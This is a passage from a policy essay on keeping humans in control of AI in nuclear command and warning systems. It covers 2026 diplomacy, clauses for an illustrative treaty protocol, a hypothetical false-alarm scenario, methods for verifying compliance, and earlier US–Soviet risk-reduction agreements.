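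The available accounts give no explanation from India for its vote. Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, has since told the First Committee, on 19 October 2026, that India supports "the principle that the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). A year earlier, India had told the committee that human judgement and oversight were essential in military uses of AI generally. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, given its tradition of firm political control over the weapons. Like the Biden–Xi statement, Tewari's principle covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not address early warning.

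Military interest in AI is strong in the areas that the narrower promises don't cover. Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network compared how American, Chinese and Russian sources discuss AI in nuclear command, in work reproduced by the Observer Research Foundation. All three discuss using it to improve early warning, and Russian sources also mention planning for retaliation. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, helping it analyse and interpret large streams of data. Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director Daryl Kimball, quotes him as evidence of a growing danger. The remark is too general to show whether the command uses AI for missile warning or only for other work. The American promises so far are loose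 enough to allow what he described.

### What changed in 2026?

The NPT's members hold a review conference about every five years. The 2026 conference was an obvious place to turn national statements into a shared one, but it ended in May without consensus. It also failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

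Washington and Beijing made more progress. When Xi visited the White House in September, he and Donald Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. According to War on the Rocks, the American government announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and said that the next exchange would take place by November. The Chinese government said that the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI "must be kept under human control". Neither government announced any means of enforcing or verifying the agreement.

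Whether the November exchange took place depends on what counts as an exchange. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also said the two sides had agreed to establish the incident channel, so it was probably not yet working.

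The two leaders met for about an hour on 19 November and discussed AI. If that conversation counts, they met their deadline. No public account describes a separate session between officials or experts, who would have to do the detailed work.

The next day Bessent announced a broader promise. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people would always have to be "involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI would not be autonomous in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the interview. The Chinese version was more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is a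 goal, and the quoted words don't mention military decisions.

Bessent's wording covers far more than the 2024 statement did, since it includes conventional operations. But "involved" is a weaker word than "control", because it would cover a person who presses a button simply on a computer's instruction. Bessent also used both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which differ greatly in scope. No joint text appears to have been published that would settle which one the leaders meant, and Bessent is a finance minister who was describing a military commitment on television. The 2024 statement therefore remains the more reliable guide to what both governments have accepted about nuclear weapons, even though one of the two presidents who made it has left office.

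Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also held a three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first of its kind. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* claims, citing the *South China Morning Post*, that the three countries were seeking an agreement there on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The joint declaration contained no such agreement, and none of its main points concerns AI. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) lists those points as reform of the United Nations, fuel production, legal immunity for state officials, and a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

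The promised dialogue could still matter. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the declaration sets out no steps for limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks. However, it adds that Xi's statement did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts to their arsenals before arms control talks. China and the United States had last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and Washington broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine. Three-way talks would give Russia the discussion among nuclear-weapon states that it said should come before any debate at the United Nations.

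It is unclear whether the General Assembly voted again on AI in nuclear command in 2026, as paragraph 4 of the resolution allowed. The First Committee did vote on a different text, Japan's annual resolution calling for the abolition of nuclear weapons. According to Jiji Press (2026), 150 states supported it on 27 October and seven opposed it, including China, Russia and North Korea, while the United States and France were among the 25 that abstained. The full Assembly was due to vote on Japan's text in early December. The committee's vote did not concern AI and was not a repeat of the 2025 vote.

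### The separate talks on autonomous weapons

News reports about "killer robots" concern a separate negotiation, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It covers weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). A group of government experts has led the work since 2017, and its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to draft elements of an agreement that might or might not be legally binding.

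The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and any one member can block a decision. On 21 November the 128 members agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 and left its legal status open, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The Swiss chair called this a concrete result. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) disputes this, and contrasts the two-year timetable with the Red Cross's call to draft binding rules within one year.

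Even a strong accord might have little effect on nuclear warning systems. A missile-warning classifier neither selects a target nor fires at one, so it would fall outside the definition. A dead hand might also fall outside it if people had chosen its targets in advance, because the machine would determine only when to fire. Some states, including India, want the definition to require all three functions (identifying, selecting and engaging), which would make that exemption more likely.

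The Geneva talks show how hard it is to agree on what human control means. Support grew in 2025 for the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which most states endorsed because it includes both control and judgement and lets the amount vary with the circumstances. But states still disagreed about its legal status. Pakistan and Austria argued that the laws of war already require such control implicitly. The United States replied that control and judgement are good ways to comply with the law but not legal requirements themselves. India and Israel questioned whether the phrase would require human control at every stage, from a weapon's design to its use.

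The nuclear promises are unclear in the same way. A government could claim to control its warning software because people designed and tested it, because an officer watches it work, or because the president can reject its conclusion. These arrangements give very different protection against a false alarm, and the Biden–Xi statement is compatible with all of them.

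## What would an international protocol have to specify?

The promises made so far would allow a president to personally order a launch even if everything the president knew about the attack came from software. A protocol would have to prevent this. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches weapons by itself, but none has formally renounced one. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle of human authority into operational safeguards.

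No government appears to have published a draft protocol, so the indented wording below is illustrative. The bans on certain machine functions and on automatic escalation follow proposals by named authors. The rules on succession, two kinds of sensor, failed links and interceptors are inferred from the failures described earlier, and no published proposal appears to include them. The other clauses draw on both published proposals and inference.

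### What counts as human control?

> Authorisation is an act by a person, after the event that prompted it, that starts one particular launch.

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals for the US and Chinese governments in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both belong to an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy, according to the Reuters report *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* in The Straits Times. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

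Jiang is right about the danger, but that phrase would be a poor basis for a treaty. Russia opposes using it, "context-appropriate human control and judgement" or even "explainability" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define these terms. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records this objection and quotes Russia's report to the 2026 NPT conference, which stated that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". Russia might therefore accept a text that described what people must do and left out the disputed terms.

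Even friendly experts have found it hard to agree on definitions. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* credits the dialogue with producing "parallel glossaries" of AI terms, which suggests that each side produced its own. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that people can control AI in various ways and that workable policies need a careful taxonomy of them. A protocol could provide that taxonomy by stating who must do what, and when.

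Most importantly, the protocol would have to specify when a human must act. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". Planners choose nuclear targets long before a war, so a dead hand loaded with a prepared plan would arguably meet the selection requirement, and a lawyer could argue that the leader who switched it on had given the authorisation. Requiring a human to act after the triggering event would rule out such a system. It would still permit Britain's letters of last resort, because a submarine commander who opens one has to act on it.

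### Which software is in scope?

> The protocol applies to any software whose output can change the readiness of nuclear forces or reach a person who assesses an attack or decides on nuclear use.

A protocol would have to cover software that only advises, because false outputs can skew people's decisions, as War on the Rocks warns. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* includes assessment, review and consultation in nuclear decision-making, as well as the final choice.

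The United States has already come close to this scope. Its 2022 promise covered actions "critical to" informing the president, but in its May 2026 report to the NPT conference it promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions.

The draft does not mention AI because a text limited to AI would not cover older automation. A faulty chip caused the 1980 alarm, and a rule that is triggered whenever two sensors agree needs no machine learning. According to a study quoted by AI Frontiers, nuclear command and control has involved "automation but not autonomy" for decades.

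The draft also applies regardless of what a buyer calls the software. The fusion software that DIU requested for missile and space threats would be covered as soon as a nuclear warning centre started using its output. Chinese officials may find this reasonable. Jiang's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* describes Beijing's growing concern about "cross-domain entanglement", in which new technology blurs the line between traditional and modern warfare.

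The clause's scope is broad enough to include weather forecasts and email, which also reach people in a warning centre, and a complete list of programs would help an attacker. The stricter duties below should therefore apply only to software that processes sensor data, assesses threats or recommends a response, though states would still argue about borderline cases. The clause also does not cover AI that searches for another state's submarines, even though such software could put more pressure on that state's leaders than anything inside their own command system.

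### Functions closed to machines

> No software may order the use of nuclear weapons, choose their targets, or begin an attack on another state's nuclear command system.

Jiang proposes red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and against AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Sisson would give humans sole authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao had earlier called for red lines that both countries recognise, starting from a hierarchy of risks that Sisson had proposed.

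As Reuters describes them, these red lines restrict who starts an attack on nuclear command systems, but they don't ban the attack. A government that deliberately blinded a warning satellite would cross neither. Banning such attacks altogether would be safer but a much larger concession, because militaries may want the option of attacking these systems in a conventional war.

Daryl Kimball, in his July 2026 speech for the Arms Control Association, wants warning algorithms to "remain physically disconnected from nuclear launch authority". This would mean that no data link could turn a warning into a launch message, and a person would have to carry the decision from one system to the other. He calls such barriers "firebreaks". In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he suggests that the nuclear-armed states hold technical talks about them. A physical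 gap protects well against a software fault that generates an order, but not against a false belief held by the person who carries the decision across it.

Kimball would also bar AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans or selecting new targets during a war. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* offers the best argument against a broad ban on such tools. A president with only minutes to decide can hardly weigh the alternatives today, and an AI tool might help by estimating the military effects and civilian harm of each. The draft could allow software to calculate the consequences of plans that people have written, but not to write or rank plans itself. That distinction would be hard to maintain, because a table of estimated deaths would effectively rank the plans.

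### Who may give the order?

> Only a person whose office the state has designated in advance may authorise nuclear use. If a person establishes that the office-holder is dead or unreachable, authority passes to the next designated person, never to software.

The protocol would need a clause that prevents launch authority from passing to a machine when the leadership goes silent. A failed telephone line could mean that the president has been killed or that a cable has broken. Software could report the failure, but a person would have to try at least one other link before declaring the president unreachable.

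China shows how difficult this might be to negotiate. According to AI Frontiers, the authority to launch Chinese nuclear weapons rests solely with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. A leader who holds power alone may not want to name a successor. Other states would worry that an enemy could use a list of successors to choose targets, and that every extra person with launch authority makes an unauthorised launch more likely. A state could publish the rule but keep the offices secret, which would address the targeting problem but not the others.

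The protocol should also cover a president who loses contact for ten minutes and returns to find a successor about to give an order. It should return authority to the president at once and require the successor to try again to reach the president immediately before ordering anything. The delay is manageable for a state whose submarines can wait for hours, but may be unacceptable to one that expects to lose its missiles in minutes.

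### Silence never means launch

> No launch may follow from silence, an expired timer, a lost link or a failure to cancel.

The nearest existing rule is the American statute's standard of "positive human actions", but it covers only the execution of a president's decision. The protocol would apply the same standard to the decision itself. This would exclude any system with a human "on the loop", which launches unless someone intervenes, and any system that launches when a countdown ends.

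The act that authorises a launch should also have no other function. If one button both acknowledged a warning and approved the recommended response, a tired officer could launch missiles when they only meant to clear a message. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She was discussing conventional targeting, but the point also applies to nuclear orders. Even a treaty that requires a separate act can't ensure that the person thinks before approving a launch.

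The strongest objection to the clause comes from Russia's circumstances. ChinaTalk summarises part of its discussion as why the United States doesn't need an automated nuclear chain of command "but Russia does". Leaders who expect to die before they can give an order have a reason to want automation. The clause would still allow some, because machines could transmit a person's order over any number of routes, including rockets like Perimeter's. Perimeter itself would comply if the officers in the bunker had to authorise the launch and were free to refuse, but nobody outside Russia can say whether that is the case.

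### Two kinds of sensor and a separate route

> No state may launch on warning until two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles have each detected the attack. At least one sensor's result must reach the decision-makers without passing through any software the two share.

Dual phenomenology loses most of its value if one learned model interprets the data from both sensors and makes the same mistake twice. The bypass is meant to expose that mistake. A radar site would process its own echoes on its own computers, without satellite data on where to look, and send the result directly to the people on the conference call.

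In the earlier illustrative figures, a warning from both satellites and radar was only about 50 percent likely to be real if the radar repeated 10 percent of the satellites' false warnings. If the separate route exposed nine in ten of those shared errors, that chance would rise to about 91 percent. The route would need its own equipment and trained staff, who would have to use it regularly, because a backup left unused for a year is unlikely to work in a crisis.

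The clause applies to confirming an attack. One good sensor should be enough to cast doubt on a warning because, for a state with submarines at sea, wrongly waiting is usually a smaller error than wrongly launching.

A state with only radars, or only satellites, could not meet the rule requiring two kinds of evidence before impact. It could count a confirmed nuclear explosion as the second kind, but that would mean giving up launch on warning. Better-equipped states would also lose that option in a glider attack, because radar confirmation would come too late.

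### What must the warning officer be able to see?

> Anyone who assesses a warning must be able to open the sensor data behind it. The display must distinguish sensors that detected the object, sensors that could have detected it but did not, and sensors that could not have detected it. No display may show a probability of attack that the state cannot test against real outcomes.

The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* notes that a human in the loop has historically been someone who could "verify and analyze the information" from the command system, as well as make launch decisions. This clause would preserve that role. Its second sentence addresses confusion over an empty radar screen, which is reassuring only if the object should be in view rather than still below the horizon.

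In practice, the last sentence would ban estimates of the probability of an attack but allow scores for whether a track is a missile, which engineers can check. Some officials would object to losing a useful summary, but an untested estimate of 93 percent is worse than no number if people treat it as a measurement.

Much of the rest should be easy to build. DIU already asks bidders to store several years of data for analysis after an event. At the same congressional hearing, Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, warned that it can be difficult to reconstruct how complex AI systems reached a recommendation. Stored data would help with that problem.

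Nobody can review much raw data in three minutes, and a president can't be expected to interpret infrared images. These are reasons to give the duty of reviewing the data to the warning teams, with enough staff to do it.

### No automatic rise in nuclear alert

> Software may recommend a change in the readiness of nuclear forces, but only a person may order it. An order to stand down must stop every step already under way.

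Kimball's firebreaks would prevent both escalation and launch without human approval. The clause applies this to alert levels by requiring a person to approve any increase, because two automated systems could otherwise keep raising their alert levels in response to each other. People could still take precautions on weak evidence, as they did in 1980 when they started the bombers' engines.

The duty to stop every step responds to the same alarm, in which the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after the all-clear.

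A military might object that even a minute matters to a bomber crew near the coast when a submarine has fired from close by. The protocol could therefore let a duty officer order reversible steps, such as starting engines, without senior approval. Dispersing mobile missiles or loading weapons would require an order from someone of higher rank, because the other side may see those steps as preparations to attack.

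### Testing and approving updates

> Any changed model counts as a new model and may not support nuclear warning until it has passed tests on withheld weapon types, inserted sensor faults and recorded events, and a named official has approved it. No model may change itself while in use.

This clause would conflict with what the Pentagon is asking companies for. DIU wants software that updates its models of weapon performance continuously and in real time, and it favours bidders who can retrain models in operational environments. Continuous learning may suit missile defence, but in nuclear warning the version in use might never have been given the test that its predecessor passed. In the earlier infrared experiments, one detector's false alarms increased about a hundredfold after it was trained on more data.

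The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a standard American framework for judging AI risks in nuclear command systems, led by the Pentagon's AI office and STRATCOM. It would also add the AI office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, so that officials assess AI risks alongside other decisions about modernising the arsenal. An international clause could require each state to have such a process but let states decide the details themselves.

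Perry World House points out that AI testing practices are already partly public because the technology is largely commercial, so a treaty could refer to them without exposing a secret programme. It adds that militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement need not be obsolete within months.

Urgent updates would be difficult to regulate. If an enemy fires a new type of missile in the first week of a war, the old model may reject it every time, and full testing of a new version could take months. The protocol could let the new version run alongside the approved one immediately and flag objects that the approved one missed, but its detections would not count towards confirmation until it had passed testing. Security patches would also need a faster route, which a careless government could use for almost any change by calling it a patch.

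### When sensors or links fail

> Software must treat a lost sensor or link as missing evidence, never as evidence of attack. Nuclear forces must stay at the readiness level a person last ordered.

This clause prevents a solar storm or a cut cable from pushing a system towards launch. But a real attacker might well begin by blinding the sensors, so the clause also requires software to ignore what could be evidence of an attack.

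Suppose, for illustration, that a satellite feed fails on one day in 100 for ordinary reasons and always fails before an attack. Losing the feed then makes an attack about 100 times more likely. A daily chance of attack of 1 in 100,000 rises to about 1 in 1,000, and a chance of 1 in 1,000 rises to about 1 in 11. Those odds justify waking people up and checking the other sensors, but they come nowhere near justifying a launch.

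People would still be free to take the failure into account. They can call the ground station and ask whether an engineer has just disconnected equipment, which is a better way to find out than relying on a formula.

### An exception for interceptors

> The protocol does not limit the automatic launch of non-nuclear missiles against missiles or aircraft in flight. An alert produced for such a launch may not count as confirmation of a nuclear attack.

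States need this exception because a Patriot battery may not have time for a person to approve every shot. The draft defines the exception by warhead and target because the word "interceptor" alone would leave a loophole. Both superpowers built nuclear-armed interceptors during the Cold War, and some air-defence missiles can also hit targets on the ground. The exception also excludes attacks on satellites, since a machine that shot down a warning satellite could start the crisis the protocol is meant to prevent.

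The second sentence prevents a low-threshold alert from an interceptor battery from entering nuclear warning through a shared network. People could still use the underlying radar data if it met the tests for nuclear warning. Other states would object that they can't see what a warhead contains, which is a fair criticism of any rule that depends on the warhead.

### Could a treaty guarantee time to decide?

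A protocol might counter haste by requiring a minimum decision time, but no published proposal for a fixed minimum appears to exist. Resolution 80/23 expresses concern about "shortened action and response windows" but gives no number. The table shows why a minimum would be hard to specify. It uses the earlier reconstructed timelines, in which the last useful order for launch under attack comes about ten minutes before impact.

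| Attack | Time from the warning teams' report to the last useful order | Time from radar detection to the last useful order |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile, intercontinental | 16 minutes | 10 minutes at most |
| Glider, intercontinental | 11 minutes | None; radar is about 7 minutes too late |
| Ballistic missile from a nearby submarine, 15-minute flight | 1 minute | Little or none |
| Glider, 1,200 km | None | None |

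Assembling the call and briefing the president take up part of this time, leaving less for the decision. A guaranteed ten minutes after radar confirmation would be barely possible in the first row and impossible in the others. A guaranteed one minute would be possible in more cases but would protect nobody. In most of these attacks, any minimum long enough to be useful would therefore be an unstated ban on launch under attack, and it would be more honest to negotiate that ban openly.

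The alternative is to require each state to be able to retaliate after an attack, so that it never has to launch on a warning to keep that ability. Enough of its weapons, command posts and successors to its leaders would have to survive. Kimball proposes something similar, asking nuclear-armed states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, likewise wants governments to judge the risks of AI within a country's wider nuclear posture. The same warning software is much less dangerous in a state that can wait to find out whether a warning is real.

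This duty has serious drawbacks. Submarines and mobile missiles are expensive, and a state with a small arsenal might comply with an arms control agreement by building more weapons. Kimball also warns that AI could help states find one another's hidden forces, so a force that can wait today may not be able to in fifteen years. Defenders of prompt launch would also say that giving it up invites an attack on the silos.

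A duty to keep forces that can wait is still better than a minimum decision time, because it removes the deadline that makes people hurry, while a minimum time only forbids them to hurry. But states without such forces would need years to comply. In the meantime, a more modest rule might work for all states, forbidding them to use automation to shorten the time that their present procedures leave for a human decision. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) lists shorter decision time among AI's risks and more decision time for leaders among its opportunities, and the rule would forbid the first use and allow the second. The rule also fits Shanahan's view, quoted in Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, that the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits. However, present procedures are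 secret, so other states would not know how much time a state's procedures originally allowed.

### Three gliders and a 93 percent score

A hypothetical country has several hundred missiles in silos and several submarines at sea. Two infrared satellites normally watch the region where a rival keeps its long-range gliders. One satellite's feed fails. Two minutes later, the other satellite detects three launches, and by minute 12 the warning software shows three gliders approaching and displays "93% confidence of attack". The last useful moment to order launch under attack is minute 15. Radar at the target could not detect the gliders until about minute 22, and they would hit at minute 25.

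| Clause | What it allows or requires at minute 12 | Where the text could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The software is covered, even if the military bought it for missile defence | Officials may call its output background information |
| Barred functions | Software may not order a launch or select targets | A leader may simply accept what it implies |
| Authorised person | The president, or a successor if a person finds the president unreachable | Three minutes may be too short to establish that |
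| Positive act | If nobody has given an order by minute 15, nothing launches | A hurried order satisfies it as well as a careful one |
| Two sensors | No launch, because only infrared has detected anything | A state may claim that the rule limits reports and not orders |
| Data and uncertainty | The display lists one infrared detection, one lost feed and a radar that cannot yet see; the 93% score does not appear | Somebody may quote the score on the telephone |
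| Alert | An officer may order bomber crews to start their engines | The rival may notice and raise its own alert |
| Updates | Only an approved version may be running | An emergency patch may have changed it that morning |
| Failed links | The lost feed may not raise the software's estimate | The model may have learned to treat silence as a sign of attack |
| Interceptors | Conventional batteries may fire automatically | Their launches may appear on the rival's warning screens |

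An attacker might have cut the missing feed, but a faulty ground-station computer could also have dropped it and corrupted the other one. With only one satellite feed left, the estimated positions of the three gliders depend partly on assumptions in the software.

Engineers could check whether the model counts a missing feed as evidence of attack by running it with the missing feed masked. If the score fell from 93 to 60 percent, the odds of attack would drop from about 13 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, and most of the apparent evidence would have come from the feed's failure. They would have to run this test during development, because nobody could run it and interpret the result in three minutes.

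The score also depends on the designers' guess about how likely an attack was before the sensors detected anything. If they assumed a severe crisis, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack that day, but the real chance was 1 in 100,000, the same sensor evidence would support a probability of about 12 percent.

Even if the 93 percent figure were right, it would not justify firing. At odds of 13 to 1, an early launch makes sense only if a mistaken nuclear war does less than 13 times as much harm as waiting through a real attack. Three warheads could destroy about three of several hundred silos, so waiting would do this country little military harm. If the gliders were aimed at its leaders, there would still be fewer than the five warheads that Wright and Fetter estimate an attacker would need to hit the main American command posts. The president could wait for radar at minute 22, or for the impact,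 and still retaliate.

Suppose the president orders a launch at minute 14 anyway. An authorised person acted deliberately, the display was not misleading, and no machine made the decision. Only the two-sensor clause would prohibit the launch, and only if it applies to the president's order as well as the warning teams' reports. That version would remove the option of launch under attack against long-range gliders, so the United States, Russia or China might refuse to sign it.

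If the same warning came from 1,200 km away, the gliders would land about eight minutes after launch. A state with American-style procedures could not fire in response before they landed, so the two-sensor clause would not take away any chance to do so. The danger would come from arrangements the state had made beforehand, such as authorizing local commanders to fire if they lost contact with the capital. The draft would allow this if the state had designated those commanders in advance, another person had declared the leadership unreachable, and the commanders waited for a second kind of evidence.

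## How could compliance be checked, and why would states agree?

Several clauses in that draft cover things a foreign government can't see, such as which version of a program is running or whether a commander is free to refuse. A state could sign the protocol and publish a procedure that follows it while giving its warning software control of its missiles, and other states would have no reliable way to find out.

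### Counting missiles and inspecting software

Missiles are large, and silos take months to build in view of other countries' satellites, so Washington and Moscow could agree to limit their numbers and check compliance. Even so, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic weapons expired on 5 February 2026, after the United States did not answer a Russian offer to keep observing its central limits (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

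A technician can replace one program with another in minutes. Suppose a state runs a banned version on one day in ten, and inspectors make 18 surprise visits a year, the most that New START allowed. The chance that at least one visit falls on a day when the banned version is running is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 percent. But if guards can keep the inspectors at the gate for an hour while somebody reinstalls the approved version, the chance of detecting the banned one is close to zero however often they come. A state that planned to switch to automatic launch only in a crisis would have even less to hide in peacetime.

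An honest state also has good reasons to refuse inspection. An inspector who learned which radar echoes the software rejects would know how to disguise a missile, so a refusal is not evidence of cheating. War on the Rocks lists detecting cheats and persuading states to disclose their capabilities among the obstacles to AI arms control.

### What each measure would prove

Governments could still offer each other partial evidence of compliance. The table ranks six measures by how much they would prove to a suspicious rival, from weakest to strongest. The ranking is an inference, because there is no public record of anyone trying most of these measures on nuclear warning software.

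| Measure | What it would show a rival | What a cheating state could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Public doctrine | What the government says it will do | Everything about the real system |
| Description of procedure | Who is supposed to act, and in what order | A different procedure for wartime |
| Summary of a national fail-safe review | The state says that people with access looked for faults | The faults, and any system the reviewers never saw |
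| Demonstration or joint exercise | Crews can follow a human procedure | An automatic mode that was off that day |
| Sealed decision records | Nobody changed the record afterwards | False entries made at the time |
| Limited technical inspection | The equipment on view met the rule during the visit | Other equipment, and later updates |

Governments can lie about their doctrine and written procedures, but a detailed lie is riskier than a vague one because it is easier to expose. A defector or a leaked manual could disprove a government's claim that two officers at a particular command post must each confirm a warning, but very little could disprove a promise to keep AI "under human control".

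The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent, periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct new reviews that cover AI. Past reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement is central and that engineers can test the technology adequately, but AI may undermine all three assumptions.

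Reviewers with full access could run old false alarms through new software and check whether crews can open the sensor data. Their own government would learn a great deal, but a rival would get only a summary. The summary might report that the reviewers found eleven faults and the military had fixed nine, but the rival couldn't verify either number. It might also doubt that a review was independent in a country where criticising the military is dangerous. Reviews therefore rank low as proof of compliance, although they might prevent more accidents than any other measure in the table. Before the 1979 false alarm, NORAD asked for a separate test computer and didn't get one. An outside reviewer could have challenged that refusal.

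A joint exercise would let officers from both countries watch each other work through a simulated false alarm. They would learn how the other side's crews question a warning, but not whether those crews would have the chance to do so in a war.

With sealed decision records, a warning centre would log each sensor report, the software version, what the display showed, and who decided what and when. A program would reduce the log to a short cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which the state would give to its rival. The rival couldn't read the log from the hash, but if the two governments later disagreed about an alarm, the owner could show the log to the rival, which could recompute the hash to check that the log hadn't been altered. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that an altered log would match is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The centre would need to add random data to each log so that the rival couldn't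 test guesses about its contents. It would also need to send a hash every hour so that the timing didn't reveal its alarms.

Comparing hashes can reveal later changes to the log, but not entries that were false when recorded. For example, an automatic system could record an approval that no officer gave. The records would also be most useful after false alarms that people caught, because anyone would be unlikely to check them after a nuclear war.

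Inspectors could check some technical limits without reading code. Kimball proposes keeping warning software physically disconnected from launch authority, and inspectors could partly verify this by following the cables out of a computer room. They might miss a hidden radio link, and the host would have to show them a room that its enemies would like to destroy. Alternatively, the two sides could agree on test cases and run the software on a sealed machine that reports only whether the software passed. The host would still have to show that the tested copy was the one in service.

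### Three agreements and what became of them

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a rule about the safety of their command systems in September 1971, when they signed the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State). Article 1 commits each side to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, "as it deems necessary". Each government judges its own compliance, and the agreement provides for consultations but not inspections.

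Article 3 is more specific and requires each side to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems, and the event could create a risk of nuclear war. A lawyer could argue that this duty did not apply to the American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, because the sensors had detected no objects. The same argument could be made about a false track generated by software, including AI. Article 5 covers other unexplained nuclear incidents, but it makes notification optional (each side "may" inform the other).

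Neither side appears to have published how often it has used Article 3, so it is hard to judge how well the article has worked. Brezhnev's protest after the 1979 alarm suggests that the agreement did little to reassure him then.

The 1971 agreement required a state to announce a planned launch only if the missile would leave its territory in the direction of the other country. Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009) explains that earlier agreements therefore missed some strategic launches. The 1988 agreement on launch notifications covered intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles wherever they were heading, and required at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area.

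This duty is much easier to check than a rule about software, because the other side's satellites will detect an unannounced launch. It also helps the people on shift if the notice reaches them, which Norway's did not in 1995. The agreement is separate from New START, so it should have survived the treaty's expiry. But it is unclear whether the exchange has continued. In February 2026, the Russian analyst Igor Korotchenko argued in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* that it should.

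Steinbruner's *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* describes a third project, which would have shared the warning data itself. Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed on the idea in September 1998, but talks stopped the next spring when Russia objected to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. Fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000 revived the project. From 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000, eighteen Russian officers worked with Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado, and both sides reportedly found the experience pleasant.

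In June 2000, Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum to create a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. George W. Bush's administration put the project under review. Fox News (2015) carries remarks from about 2001 in which Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, blamed the delay on Russia's insistence that the United States pay taxes on the equipment and accept liability for the construction. By June 2001, the intended building stood empty on an overgrown lot.

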